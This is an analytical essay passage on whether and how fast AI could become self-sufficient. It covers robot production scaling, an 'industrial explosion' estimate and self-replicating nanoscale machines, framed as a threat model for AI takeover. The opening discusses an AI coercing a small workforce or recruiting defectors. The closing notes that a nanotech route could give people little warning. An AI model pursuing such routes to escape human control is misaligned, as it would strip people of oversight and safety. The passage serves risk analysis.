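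This number matters for takeover too. If an AI needs ten million people, it has to keep a large part of society functioning and obedient. If it needs only a few hundred, coercing them or finding willing defectors may be enough. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole production chain, work out how many people it depends on, and track the number over time. Lee would watch whether companies buy many humanoid robots or mostly specialised ones with human assistants. Buying mostly specialised robots would suggest that people still have an essential role.

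### When ten million robots would be working

Lee's other main objection is that a robot wouldn't be economically viable if it had to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Cotra asks whether we could simply extrapolate robot production once everyone agreed that the robots were good enough.

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year, roughly the current rate that Cotra mentions, and output doubles every year. Output in year n is then

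10,000 × 2^(n−1).

If robots last indefinitely, the number working is the total built so far. If they last a year, it is about one year's output, and if they last a week, about one week's output.

| How long each robot lasts | Year when ten million are working | Output that year |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | Tenth | 5.1 million |
| One year | Eleventh | 10.2 million |
| One week | Seventeenth | 655 million |

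Poor durability delays the result less than one might expect. Robots that last only a year delay it by a year, and robots that last only a week delay it by seven years. But such short-lived robots would be expensive. Unitree sells the child-sized G1 for around $13,500, and at that price, the 655 million robots would cost almost $9 trillion. Nobody would pay that for a workforce of about 12.6 million, so output would stop doubling long before production reached that level.

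The calculation also assumes that broken robots are never repaired. If another robot could fix each weekly breakdown in an hour, ten million robots would need ten million hours of repairs a week. About 60,000 robots working around the clock could do that, though making the spare parts would take additional work. How easily robots can be repaired could therefore matter more than how often they break down.

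The growth rate matters just as much. If output doubled every two years, ten million long-lasting robots would be working in the eighteenth year instead of the tenth. It is also unclear whether ten million would be enough. If they worked day and night at human speed, they would do as much work as 42 million people on 40-hour weeks. But current robots are slower than people, and many of the ten million would be in the wrong place.

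### An industrial explosion

In this example, output grows at a fixed rate, regardless of who pays for it. But robots could build the factories, mines and power stations needed to make more robots. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion. He assumes that AGI can already do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could then do physical work too.

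Binder estimates the speed from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Using a method from von Neumann, he calculates the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if machines replaced the workers. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. He assumes no new science or technology.

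The growth comes from reinvestment. Suppose an economy produces goods each year worth 80% of its equipment, and 10% of the equipment wears out. If it reinvests everything, its equipment grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If it reinvests only a fifth, its equipment grows by 6% a year and takes 12 years to double. The present economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers, a limit that robots would remove.

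Growth would start more slowly. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double at first because there are few robots or machine tools. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years, sooner than in the scaling example, because investors would put so much money into it. Material shortages wouldn't stop this growth, since mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy that used solar and nuclear power instead could still double in about two years.

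His figures partly resolve Lee's worry about repair. Robots and chips would be such a small part of the economy that making them ten times more expensive would hardly slow growth. A tenfold increase would allow for robots that lasted six months instead of five years, but not robots that lasted a week. In an interview with Forethought, Binder also discusses why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. If output doubles every year, five-year-old machines come from a generation one thirty-second the size of the current one, so making them last another ten years is worth little.

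His answer to the problem of tasks that robots can't do works less well for self-sufficiency. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to those tasks from all the others, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good argument as long as there are people to do the work, but if everyone had died, the missing 5% of tasks could bring production to a halt. An industrial explosion could therefore begin well before AI became self-sufficient.

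Rapid industrial growth could also shift power between countries. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. A country with a quarter of the world's output that grew this fast would overtake all the others combined in about 20 months if they kept growing at 3%. But its rivals would have strong reasons to copy it. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race. It also considers a case for doubling times as short as a week. None of this growth requires a single AI agent, since the robots could belong to thousands of competing firms. But if one government controlled the robots, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage from industry alone, even if its AI had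 no goals of its own.

### New biological or nanoscale technology

Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human labour, then self-replicating machines take over, and finally manufacturers can place individual atoms precisely. Cotra thinks an AI might skip the large robots on its way to self-sufficiency. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These might use common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so they wouldn't need a worldwide supply chain.

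Bacteria show that something very small can copy itself within hours. A gram of tiny machines that doubled once a day would become more than a million tonnes in 40 days if supplies never ran out, which would make estimates based on robot factories irrelevant. But bacteria copy only themselves. Machines that replaced today's industry would also have to compute, supply power and build useful things under control, and nobody has made anything close to that.

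Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way to do this, but that it could require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. The disagreement is mostly about how much superhuman intelligence can speed up discovery. Better theories and simulations would reduce the number of experiments needed, but some would still fail for reasons nobody had predicted, and living material takes time to grow. Cotra doesn't think anyone can be confident that this route is very unlikely.

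The early work would still need laboratories, equipment and probably human staff, so people would have some chance to notice it. But they might have much less warning than with robots, because the number of robots, mines and chip factories could stay the same until the new technology worked.
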